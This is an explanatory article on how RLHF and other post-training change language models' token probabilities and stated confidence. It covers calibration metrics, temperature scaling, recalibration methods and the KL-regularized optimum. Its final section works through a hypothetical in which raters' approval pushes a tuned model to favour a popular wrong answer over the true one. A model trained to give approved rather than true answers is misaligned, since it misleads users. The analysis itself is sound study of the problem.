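# Stated confidence and token probabilities in language models after RLHF

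## What are token probabilities, stated confidence and calibration?

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, write text one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one. Most chatbots have also gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards responses people prefer. RLHF tends to make a model's probabilities for its own answers too high. Since 2023 several research groups have found that the confidence these models state when asked is more accurate than their token probabilities. Other groups have found the opposite, and it is not yet clear why the results differ.

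Suppose a user asks such a model for the capital of Kazakhstan and it answers "Astana". The software splits the name into two tokens, and the model gives the first a probability of 0.97 and the second, given the first, 0.98. The product, 0.95, is the token probability of the answer. If the user asked the same question a hundred times and the software drew tokens at random according to the model's probabilities, about 95 of the replies would be "Astana". The user then asks how sure the model is, and it writes "70%", which is its stated confidence.

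The model produced that 70% the same way it produced "Astana", by giving the characters enough probability for the software to pick them, not by reading an internal measurement. An ordinary classifier outputs a number, whereas a language model outputs a string such as "Confidence: 80%". *ConfTuner* (2025), which describes a way of training models to state their confidence, treats this as the central difficulty, because training has to make the meaning of the string match the chance of being right. The string "70%" also has its own token probability, perhaps 0.4, with "80%" slightly less likely. That 0.4 is the chance that the model writes "70%", not the chance that Astana is the capital.

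### Ways of getting a confidence score

Token probabilities are easiest to interpret on multiple-choice questions. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, listed the options under letters and read off the probability of each letter. Each option is then a single token, so the probability isn't split between different phrasings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". The model still gives some probability to tokens that aren't answers, so Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, divide the probability of the chosen label by the total for all the permitted labels.

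Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, score a free-text answer by the geometric mean of its token probabilities, which is about 0.97 for "Astana". They use the mean because the product of the probabilities, which is the likelihood of the whole answer, is small for long answers regardless of their quality. They point out that the score is not necessarily the probability that the answer is correct, and that it depends on the text before the answer.

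Researchers can also ask a model the same question many times and count how often it gives the same answer. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, did this because many chatbot companies did not release token probabilities. They sampled ten replies per question and had another language model decide which were equivalent. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, likewise group replies by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer, and use the largest group's share of the replies as the confidence. An answer's share of the samples estimates the probability that the model gives that answer, in any wording. With ten samples, the estimate can only be a multiple of 0.1.

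Another approach is to ask the model whether an answer is correct. Kadavath and colleagues show the model a question with a proposed answer, ask whether the answer is (A) True or (B) False, and read the probability of "(A)", which they call P(True). Researchers without access to token probabilities can estimate P(True) by asking repeatedly and taking the share of "True" replies. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) uses this as one of its two variants. P(True) is a token probability, but it reflects the model's judgment of the answer, so it can differ from the probability of writing that answer. A model could give 0.95 to writing "Astana" and only 0.6 to "True" when asked whether "Astana" is correct.

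Researchers can get a model's stated confidence with a prompt alone. Tian and colleagues asked for a probability either in the same reply as the answer or in a second turn, and in some prompts they asked for several guesses with a probability for each. They also let the model choose from a list of phrases running from "Almost certain" to "Almost no chance", which they converted to numbers using a survey of 123 people. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) shows the model its full response and asks for a score from 0 (completely unsure) to 100 (absolutely certain).

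Letter probabilities, answer likelihoods, agreement among samples and P(True) all come from the model's output distribution, which a researcher can read directly or estimate by sampling. Only stated confidence comes from the content of what the model writes, but it can also be read from the distribution. In one test, *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) has the model express confidence as a digit from 0 to 9, each standing for a tenth of the scale. The test then averages the midpoints of those tenths, weighted by the probability of each digit.

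### Pretraining and what comes after it

Pretraining adjusts a model to lower its log loss on a very large body of text. The log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next in the text. A model with no other training is called a base model. It continues text and does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, which correctly completed a sentence about the US president in 2006 and then continued with state governors, executive orders and the calendar for 2009.

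A model lowers its log loss by matching its probabilities to observed frequencies. If it puts 0.7 on its answer to each of a set of questions and 60% of those answers are right, its average loss is −0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3, or 0.696, using natural logarithms and treating each question as right or wrong. Putting 0.6 on each answer would give a loss of 0.673, the lowest possible using one probability for all the questions, while 0.95 would give 1.23. Nakkiran and colleagues argue from a similar case that a base model should not have such an easy reduction in loss still available. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by examining whether rescaling all the larger probabilities by one factor would lower the loss.

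Nakkiran and colleagues prove only part of this argument, and they expect it to hold only where the model can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to reach a given answer. The argument also applies only to loss on new text, not to training loss. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) found that image classifiers trained with the same loss were badly overconfident. Once a network gets nearly all its training examples right, it can lower the training loss further only by raising its confidence.

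Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues training with the same loss on example responses, often ones that people or stronger models wrote for this purpose. It teaches the model the question-and-answer format. The loss still favors probabilities that match frequencies, but these are now the frequencies in the example responses.

RLHF changes what a language model is rewarded for. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* why a developer might want this. If half of all people hold some misconception, a model should know about it, but developers don't want the model to assert it in half of its replies. In RLHF, human raters compare pairs of responses, and a separate reward model learns to predict which response they prefer. The language model is then trained to maximize the reward model's score minus a KL penalty, which is weighted by a number β and grows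 as the model's output distribution moves away from the starting model's. The language model is now called a policy, a rule that gives a probability to each possible action, where the actions are tokens or whole answers. This objective doesn't directly reward matching frequencies, but the penalty keeps the model near a starting point that may already have matched them.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, optimizes the same objective without a separate reward model by training directly on the preference pairs. Each update raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, relative to the starting model. Updates are largest for pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order.

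Most released chatbots have had more than one of these treatments. Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe that Lambert describes, uses about a million examples for SFT, about a million preference pairs, and then reinforcement learning on about ten thousand prompts, with rewards that depend on whether a response passes a check. RLHF is therefore only one of several possible causes when a released model is overconfident. Isolating the effect of a single stage requires comparing copies of the same model from before and after it.

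### Calibration and how to measure it

Confidence is calibrated when it matches accuracy. Guo and colleagues formally define calibration to mean that, for every p between 0 and 1, answers with confidence p are correct with probability p. For example, of a hundred answers with confidence 0.8, eighty should be correct.

Expected calibration error (ECE) sums up the departures from this in one number. The researcher sorts the answers into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

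ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Suppose a model gives ten answers at 90% confidence and gets seven right, then gives ten at 60% and gets six right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.20 and 0, and each bin holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.10. Published ECE figures depend somewhat on how the answers are binned. Guo and colleagues use bins of equal width, while Kadavath and colleagues put an equal number of predictions in each bin.

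A forecaster can get a low ECE without knowing anything about the individual questions. Thirteen of those twenty answers were right, so a forecaster who states 65% every time has an ECE of zero. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, make the same point with a model that always states 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. The constant forecaster's confidence doesn't help someone decide whether to check an answer, because it is the same for right and wrong answers.

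Two other measures catch this. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0; lower is better. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half, so that 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect separation. For the same twenty answers:

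| Confidence given to the two groups of ten | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60% | 0.10 | 0.245 | 0.555 |
| 65% and 65% | 0 | 0.228 | 0.5 |
| 70% and 60% | 0 | 0.225 | 0.555 |

Lowering the overconfident group from 90% to 70% fixes the ECE but doesn't change the AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores. The Brier score depends on both scale and order. The constant forecaster gets a better Brier score than the overconfident model, and the calibrated model that separates the groups does better than both. The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, which *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines as a rule under which forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probabilities they actually hold. Log loss is also proper, but ECE is not, because a forecaster can bring it to zero by stating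 the average accuracy every time.

Temperature scaling is the standard correction for probabilities that are too extreme. It raises the probability of each option to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to sum to one. Temperatures above 1 flatten the distribution. If "Astana" has 0.95 and a single rival city has the other 0.05, a temperature of 3.5 lowers "Astana" to 0.70, the confidence the model stated. Researchers must use one temperature for the whole set of questions, and they usually choose the one that gives the lowest log loss on questions with known answers. Scaling never changes the order of the options, so accuracy stays the same. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that no other linear rescaling has this property. Tian and colleagues apply the same correction to stated confidences, so any comparison of token probabilities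 with stated confidences has to specify which of them, if either, were scaled.

Developers seldom publish these figures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found that none included calibration results, although OpenAI had included them in its GPT-4 report. Much of the evidence comes from outside researchers, who work with open models or with whatever data a company's interface provides.

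### Belief and value

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, from 0 to 1. In the textbook account, someone with a credence of 0.7 that Astana is the capital of Kazakhstan would pay up to 70 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it is. The action value of an answer is the expected reward for giving it. A soft action value also includes the penalty for diverging from the base model.

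Credence and action value can differ widely. If Astana has a credence of 0.7 and no other city has more than 0.1, then naming Astana is the best reply almost every time, and a policy that does so with probability 0.95 need not be mistaken about Kazakhstan. This reading suggests that a tuned model's token probabilities measure how good an answer is to give, and that its stated probabilities better reflect its degrees of belief. Either claim could be true without the other. For example, token probabilities might be a distorted record of belief, with no useful relation to value, and still match accuracy less well than the probabilities the model states. Better calibration would not be enough to establish the claim about belief. A model that always writes "70%", tested on questions it gets right 70% of the time, would have an ECE of zero, but its "70%" would carry no information about Kazakhstan.

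## What happens to answer-token probabilities after RLHF?

The best-known evidence that tuning damages calibration is a pair of plots in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). They compare GPT-4's calibration before and after post-training (all training after pretraining) on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 academic and professional subjects. OpenAI binned the probabilities the model gave to each of the letters A to D and plotted how often the options in each bin were correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.007 for the base model and 0.074 for the post-trained one.

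The second figure, 0.074, looks small next to later results, partly because OpenAI plotted all four options, while most later studies count only the option the model chooses. Suppose a model gives its chosen letter a probability of 0.97 and the other three 0.01 each, and is right 80% of the time. Its probability for the chosen letter is 0.17 too high. One of the other letters is correct 20% of the time, but their probabilities add up to only 0.03, so their total is 0.17 too low. The average gap over the four options is 0.34 ÷ 4, or 0.085, half the gap for the chosen letter. If OpenAI computed its ECE over every option it plotted, then 0.074 corresponds to overconfidence of roughly 0.15 in the answers GPT-4 chose.

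The base and RLHF versions did equally well on average on the multiple-choice exams that OpenAI tried, so calibration got worse without a general loss of accuracy. OpenAI did not ask either version to state its confidence. It also did not plot a version with SFT but no reinforcement learning, and it withheld the details of its training method, so the plots can't show whether RLHF or some earlier stage worsened calibration.

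Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic had seen the same thing a year earlier. They mostly studied base models, but as a quick experiment they also plotted the calibration of a chatbot policy they had trained from one of those models with RLHF. It looked very miscalibrated, which they expected because reinforcement learning pushes a model towards whatever earns the most reward. A single temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three tests.

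A temperature of 2.5 is a strong correction. With two options, it lowers a probability of 0.89 to 0.70, and one of 0.996 to 0.90. If this single adjustment corrects the probabilities, RLHF has mostly sharpened the base model's distribution and otherwise changed it little. Kadavath and colleagues cited a similar result from earlier work on gender bias, in which RLHF policies scored much like a base model run at a lower temperature. They warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that changing the temperature could not fix.

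### Comparisons on open models

Both of those results came from companies testing their own unreleased base models. Outside researchers could repeat the comparison once Meta released base and tuned versions of its Llama models. Tian and colleagues compared Llama-2-70B with its chat version and found that RLHF generally made the token probabilities less calibrated.

*Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting* (He, Cui and colleagues, 2023) compared Llama and Llama 2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) with two tuned families, Vicuna and Llama-2-Chat, on seven multiple-choice tasks. Averaged over the tasks, every tuned model had a higher expected calibration error (ECE) than its base model. For example, the 33-billion-parameter versions of Llama and Vicuna each got about 58% of MMLU questions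 right with five solved examples in the prompt, but Llama's average confidence was also about 58%, while Vicuna's was 76%.

The solved examples matter, because base models are not calibrated under every prompt. He and colleagues split the probability of an answer into two factors:

P(answer) = P(replying in the required format) × P(answer, given that format)

Suppose a base model gives "B" a raw probability of 0.14 but has only a 0.2 chance of starting its reply with any answer letter. Given that it replies with a letter, its confidence in "B" is 0.7. For this reason, the base models were underconfident when the choices were bare letters and the prompt contained no examples. With five examples, they almost always replied with a letter, and their confidence was well calibrated. The tuned models already replied with letters, and the examples barely affected their calibration. Comparing raw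 letter probabilities without examples can therefore make a base model look worse calibrated than it is.

Answer options, like formatting, can affect a base model's calibration. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option of each MMLU question with "none of the above", calibration became much worse, even for their largest model, which seemed biased against choosing that option.

In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) removed the effect of formatting by dividing each letter's probability by the total for all four letters. They tested four tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 2,000 questions drawn from MMLU, a set of medical entrance exams and a set of elementary science questions. They then tried two remedies: temperature scaling, and five more rounds of fine-tuning on 3,000 questions of the same kinds, using the ordinary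 log loss on the correct letter.

| Tuned model | Accuracy as released | ECE as released | ECE after temperature scaling | ECE after further fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Tülu version | 62% | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 |
| Vicuna 7B | 43% | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 62% | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 |
| Mistral 7B | 63% | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 |

These figures count only the chosen option. Xiao and colleagues also computed the error averaged over all four options. For the Tülu model it was 0.095, about half the 0.195 for the chosen option alone, as the arithmetic above suggests. So the errors here are probably not much larger than GPT-4's.

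The models kept what they had learned from preference training after the extra fine-tuning. Xiao and colleagues measured how often each model gave the response people preferred a higher probability than the other response in a pair. For the Tülu model, this share rose from 73% to 75%, and accuracy also rose slightly. This kind of overconfidence doesn't seem to be a necessary result of teaching a model what people like.

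The remedies were also tested on ARC-Challenge, a set of harder school science questions not used in the fine-tuning. For OLMo 2, temperature scaling lowered the ECE only from 0.133 to 0.116, whereas fine-tuning lowered it to 0.023. For the Tülu model, each remedy lowered the ECE from 0.121 to about 0.07.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested free-text answers to trivia and math questions, which are closer to ordinary chatbot use than multiple-choice letters. They drew 50 replies to each question, with five solved examples in the prompt, and used the agreement among the replies as the measure of confidence. The models ranged from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. For each of over 650 combinations of model, dataset and reply style, they measured calibration with a smoothed form of ECE that has no hard edges between bins. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a phrase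 or a sentence, even those with under a billion parameters. Many of the tuned models were not, and these were usually overconfident. Because the answers were free text, this difference can't be an artifact of how models treat the letters A to D.

### Which stage of training raises the confidence?

Nakkiran and colleagues tested Mistral-7B as a base model, after SFT, and after SFT followed by DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. They expected this from their theory, because SFT keeps the log loss of pretraining and DPO does not. The theory removes the reason to expect calibration after DPO, but it doesn't imply that DPO must destroy it.

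Other researchers found that calibration starts to worsen before RLHF. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) attributes the problem to instruction tuning, which is supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on instructions and responses. A study by He and colleagues tested 7-billion-parameter Llama models on MMLU after each training stage, with no solved examples in the prompt. Average confidence rose after SFT and again after preference training, whether or not accuracy improved.

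Vicuna's results suggest that reinforcement learning alone doesn't explain these changes in confidence. Xiao and colleagues list Vicuna as an RLHF model, but their appendix describes it as a Llama model that its developers fine-tuned on about 125,000 conversations shared by users, which is SFT. If that description is right, the gap of 18 percentage points between Llama's confidence and Vicuna's arose without any reinforcement learning on Vicuna itself. The conversations came from ShareGPT, a site where people posted their exchanges with ChatGPT, so Vicuna may have picked up some of its confidence by imitating a model that had been through RLHF. None of these studies tested that possibility.

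Some of the disagreement could come from differences in measurement. He et al. measured the stages using letter probabilities and no examples, while Nakkiran et al. used free-text replies and five examples. Base models can be underconfident in the setting He et al. used, and a rise in confidence is not harmful if the model was underconfident before.

But the effect of SFT also depends on which tokens the loss covers, as an experiment by Xiao and colleagues shows. Fine-tuning on the correct letters alone gave the low errors in the table. When they applied the same log loss to the question text as well, accuracy on the test questions rose to about 90%, but calibration was poor. They had to add a separate penalty for calibration error, which lowered the Tülu model's ECE to 0.090 with an accuracy of 83%. On ARC-Challenge, that version was no more accurate than the one trained on letters alone.

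So training with a log loss does not by itself keep a model calibrated. Repeated passes over a small training set may have made the model overconfident, as happened with Guo and colleagues' image classifiers. This is a guess, but it would explain why SFT looks harmless in one study and harmful in another. The Mistral comparison is still the clearest evidence of how each training stage affects calibration on free-text answers. It found that preference training caused most of the loss of calibration, though it covers only one family of models and one preference method.

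### Where calibration survives tuning

Xiao and colleagues overstate the problem when they call poor calibration a universal issue in models with preference training. They chose their four models partly because those models were badly calibrated, and they left out Meta's official Llama-3.1-8B because it showed "decent calibration performance" in their tests. Meta's tuned model and the Tülu version they tested share a base model, so the training recipe must make a large difference. Whether the calibration of Meta's model is decent is a matter of judgment. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*, measured an ECE of 0.108 for it, a little over half of what Xiao and colleagues found for the Tülu version on different questions.

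Models that take images as well as text are another partial exception. *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) compared several of them before and after fine-tuning, on visual tests and ordinary text questions, and found no consistent change in calibration. This is evidence about fine-tuning in general, and only weak evidence about RLHF.

Strong models can also look calibrated simply because they are seldom wrong. A model that is always certain and gets 95% of its answers right has an ECE of only 0.05. Nakkiran and colleagues found that, among overconfident models, accuracy limited how large the calibration error could be but otherwise had little relation to it. A low ECE from a recent model on an easy test is therefore weak evidence that tuning did not change its calibration.

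The same caution applies to comparisons between model generations. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on questions from the US medical licensing exam. Answers that GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5 answers with a similar probability were right only 55% of the time. The two models differ in far more than their post-training, and the improvement fits with the finding of Kadavath and colleagues that larger base models are better calibrated on multiple-choice questions.

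Later OpenAI models still put high probability on a single answer. According to *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025), GPT-4o Mini returned a raw confidence of exactly 1.0 on 45.7% of MMLU questions, and GPT-4o did so on 22.7%. Temperature scaling cannot change a probability of exactly 1, because 1 raised to any power is still 1. The researchers transformed the raw scores before fitting a correction, after which GPT-4o's ECE was at most 0.048 on every test. When they discarded answers with a corrected confidence below 90%, the error rate among the rest was roughly 10% or less.

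Tuned models can also be underconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues found this on grade-school math problems when the models wrote out their reasoning first, though the same kind of prompt made them overconfident on harder, competition-style problems. Base models that reasoned first were underconfident on both. The underconfidence can arise because the researchers measured confidence as the share of a model's attempts that gave its most common answer. If a model reaches the right answer in 60 out of 100 attempts at every problem and its other attempts scatter among different mistakes, its most common answer is always right, but its confidence is only 0.6. Their theory also predicts calibration only where a model can estimate how likely it is to reach a given answer before it starts reasoning, which it can't do on these problems.

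They tested that last condition directly on Qwen2.5 base models, an open family from Alibaba. For each model, they trained a small add-on to predict the spread of the model's final answers from the question alone. The model tended to be calibrated where the add-on predicted well, and calibration error was high where it predicted badly, which was mostly when the model reasoned first.

### Using the base model to correct the tuned one

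Finding the right temperature normally requires questions with known answers. If the base model is already calibrated, its probabilities can be used instead of those answers. He et al. (2023) proposed a correction of this kind, which uses the base model's probabilities and a few solved examples for each task.

*Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) calibrates the tuned model without known answers. Its method, DACA, chooses the temperature that brings the tuned model's probabilities closest to the base model's, using only questions on which the two models pick the same option. Matching them on the other questions would leave the tuned model underconfident. Suppose the tuned model has learned something new and gives 0.9 to "B", while the base model prefers "C" and gives "B" only 0.2. The base model's confidence in "C" doesn't show how sure the tuned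 model should be about "B".

A base model can correct the confidence of a tuned model that wasn't trained from it. In one test, *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* used the base version of Gemma-3-12B to correct the much larger DeepSeek-V3 on medical questions. Gemma's expected calibration error was 0.044, and DeepSeek-V3's was 0.067 after the correction. A successful correction therefore doesn't prove that the method has recovered the probabilities the tuned model had before tuning. It may only have found a sensible overall level of confidence for that kind of question.

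DACA discards every question on which the models disagree. Luo and colleagues found a way to use those questions by examining the models' layers. A language model processes text through a series of layers, and researchers can convert the state of each layer into provisional probabilities for the four answer letters. When the tuned and base models chose the same answer, their provisional probabilities stayed close through the layers, and the main difference was the tuned model's higher final confidence. When they chose different answers, the probabilities suddenly diverged at one of the middle layers.

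For questions of the second kind, the Dual-Align method measures how evenly the score of each model's final answer is spread over the layers after the split. It then searches for a temperature that makes the tuned model's spread resemble the base model's. It does not use the base model's confidence in its own answer. Dual-Align compares the spreads because the tuned model's most extreme confidence went with an abnormally uneven spread, which was not observed in the base model. Each question counts partly towards this goal and partly towards matching the final probabilities, with the balance set by how sharply the models diverge. The output is still one temperature for the whole set of questions.

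| Tuned model | ECE as released | ECE with DACA | ECE with Dual-Align |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.108 | 0.078 | 0.029 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.167 | 0.051 | 0.024 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.238 | 0.168 | 0.052 |

These released models are newer than those He and colleagues studied, and the largest has the worst calibration. The problem did not lessen between 2023 and 2025, at least among open models of this size.

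Luo and colleagues also fitted a temperature using the correct answers, which shows roughly how well any single temperature could do. The resulting ECE was 0.015 for Llama and 0.023 for Qwen. Since a temperature hardly changes how a model's answers rank by confidence, these two models' probabilities must have been wrong mainly in scale, much as Kadavath and colleagues found with their RLHF policy. Tuning had mostly preserved the information about which answers were likely to be right.

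Xiao and colleagues report less encouraging results. After they fitted a temperature, their four models still had an ECE of between 0.060 and 0.113. They used one temperature for a mixture of three tests, and the models may have needed different corrections for medicine and elementary science. Heavier preference training may also have distorted the models' probabilities in the way Kadavath and colleagues feared. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (August 2026) continues the work on better corrections, again using the DPO versions of Tülu and OLMo 2, and measures calibration on free-text answers as well as multiple-choice questions.

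## Do tuned token probabilities express the value of an answer or belief in it?

Flattening a tuned model's probabilities with a single temperature removes much of the overconfidence that appears after tuning. This may be because RLHF balances reward against a KL penalty, which can leave a calibrated model with a sharper version of its original distribution. The same mathematics is the basis for reading a tuned model's token probabilities as action values rather than degrees of belief.

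### The optimum under a KL penalty

Let π_base(y|x) be the probability that the base model gives answer y to question x, and let r(x,y) be the reward for that answer. RLHF looks for the policy π with the highest value of

E[r(x,y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_base)

The expectation is over answers drawn from π. The KL term is the average of log(π/π_base) over the same answers, and it is zero when π and π_base match.

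*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short derivation of the best policy. The probabilities must sum to one, so the derivation adds a multiplier λ for that constraint and then sets the derivative for each answer to zero:

r(x,y) − β [log π(y|x) − log π_base(y|x) + 1] + λ = 0

Solving for log π gives log π_base + r/β plus a constant that is the same for every answer to the question. In terms of probabilities, the optimum is

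π*(y|x) ∝ π_base(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β)

The best policy therefore multiplies each base probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, then rescales the results to sum to one. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) proves that, for any β above zero, this optimum is unique and gives some probability to every answer the starting model could give. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the formula to work on control theory by Kappen in 2005 and Todorov in 2007.

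Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. The base model is calibrated and gives its preferred answer a probability of 0.7. Across questions that look like this one to the model, the preferred answer is right 70% of the time, so its expected reward is 0.7 and the other answer's is 0.3. With β = 0.2, tuning raises the odds of the preferred answer from 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, to 2.3 × exp(0.4/0.2), or about 17, which is a token probability of 0.945.

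A policy that gives the preferred answer with probability 0.945 scores higher than either extreme. Its expected reward is 0.678 and its penalty is 0.038, for a net score of 0.640. A policy that stays at 0.7 has no penalty, so its net score is its expected reward of 0.58. A policy that always gives the preferred answer has an expected reward of 0.70 and a penalty of 0.071, for a net score of 0.629.

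| Credence in the preferred answer | Token probability after training | Temperature that undoes the change | Result of using 3.2 for all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.80 | 3.5 | 0.61 |
| 0.7 | 0.945 | 3.4 | 0.71 |
| 0.9 | 0.998 | 2.8 | 0.87 |

A single temperature corrects most of the distortion, much as Kadavath and colleagues found with their RLHF policy. The correction works less well when questions differ in how many plausible answers they have, because the temperature needed depends on that number. If the other 0.3 is spread evenly over three rivals, the preferred answer's token probability rises to 0.98, and the temperature that undoes the change is 2.5 instead of 3.4.

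For two answers, the general rule is simplest in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). A credence of p gives log-odds after training of

log(p/(1 − p)) + (2p − 1)/β

The model's credence in an answer affects the tuned probability twice, once through the base model's probability and once through the expected reward. The resulting overconfidence is like that of someone who counts the same evidence twice.

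The rule assumes that the model can't distinguish the questions it will get right from the similar-looking ones it will get wrong. If it memorizes the answer to a training question, the expected reward on that question is 1 for the right answer and 0 for the wrong one, and the odds of the right answer rise by a factor of exp(5), or about 148.

### Log-probabilities as action values

Most answers are longer than one token, and a reward usually arrives only at the end. Reinforcement learning handles such delays with a Q-function, which gives the total future reward for taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, apply this to language models. The state is the text so far and the action is the next token. At the optimum,

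β log π*(a|s) = Q*(s,a) − V*(s)

Here V*(s) is the value of the state, β log Σ exp(Q*(s,a)/β), where the sum runs over all possible next tokens. Researchers call these values "soft" because V* is a smoothed version of the maximum of Q*(s,a) over those tokens. *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies* (2017) explains that V* approaches the ordinary maximum as β goes to zero.

This Q* includes β log π_base as well as the reward. In the example with a credence of 0.7, if each answer is a single token, Q* is 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.7 = 0.629 for the preferred answer and 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.3 = 0.059 for the other. The reward contributes 0.40 of the 0.57 difference, and the base model's preference contributes 0.17.

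A tuned model's raw log-probability is therefore a poor measure of how good an answer is. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) uses the formula to show that when two answers have equal rewards, the ratio of their probabilities is the same in the optimal tuned model as in the base model. If "Astana" and "The capital is Astana" earn the same reward but the base model writes the short form nine times as often, the optimal tuned model does too, whatever the value of β.

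Subtracting the base model's log-probability from the tuned model's removes the base model's preference. The result, multiplied by β, is β log(π*/π_base), called the log-ratio here. It equals the reward minus a constant that depends only on the question. In the example, the log-ratio is 0.060 for the preferred answer and −0.340 for the other, and the gap of 0.4 equals the difference in expected reward. This works only with the model used as the reference for the KL penalty during training, which has often already been through SFT. In that case, using the original base model instead would mix the effects of SFT with those of reward.

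For a token in the middle of an answer, the log-ratio measures how much that token improves the prospects of the whole response. *Soft Policy Optimization* (Cohen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) derives this for programming problems where a solution either passes or fails. The soft value, which measures these prospects, gives more weight to successful continuations than a plain average does. If half of the base model's continuations earn 1 and half earn 0, the average is 0.5, but with β = 0.2 the soft value is 0.86. It is higher because the optimal policy will mostly choose the continuations that succeed, provided it can recognize them.

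A small demonstration by Rafailov and colleagues suggests that log-ratios reflect value in practice. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with DPO on human preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. They then introduced two errors into a correct summary of a post about a job offer, changing a salary of 38,000 to 250,000 and an entry-level position to a management one. The log-ratios changed mostly at the altered words, even though the training data had ranked only whole summaries. The examples were selected, so they don't show how often this works. They also don't separate value from belief, because the words that made the summary worse were the false ones.

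In the same study, high probability under the tuned model was a sign of quality only up to a point. The study used beam search, which keeps several partial responses and looks for the most probable complete one. Keeping five partial responses at once raised the rate at which GPT-4 preferred the model's summaries by 10 to 15%. With more than five, the summaries became extremely long and this win rate fell.

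A developer can also train a model's log-ratios to estimate value directly. *Direct Value Optimization* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) estimates how promising a solution is after each reasoning step, then trains the log-ratio for that step to match the change in the estimate. Three rounds of this training raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on grade-school math problems from 74.6% to 80.6%. Ordinary RLHF produces the same relationship between log-ratios and value only if training gets close to the optimum.

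### When raters reward approval, or the penalty is weak

So far the reward has been 1 for a true answer and 0 for a false one, so an answer's expected reward equals the credence in it. Human raters instead reward answers they approve of. Suppose the base model gives 0.7 to Astana and 0.3 to Almaty, which was the capital until 1997. Because many raters remember the old capital, they approve of "Astana" 40% of the time and "Almaty" 80% of the time. With β = 0.2, tuning lowers the token probability of "Astana" from 0.7 to 0.24. Changing the temperature can't undo this, because the order of the answers has changed. The log-ratios still measure value correctly, but value here means expected approval from the raters.

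Careless raters have a milder effect. If they approve of 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, the difference in expected reward shrinks from 0.4 to 0.16. A credence of 0.7 then becomes a token probability of 0.84 instead of 0.945, so noisy but honest ratings should make a model less overconfident than perfect ones. The outcome depends on whether the errors favor wrong answers overall. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models training with unreliable checks and finds that any KL penalty prevents total collapse. But if the reward favors bad responses overall, the policy gets arbitrarily close to giving only bad responses as β approaches zero.

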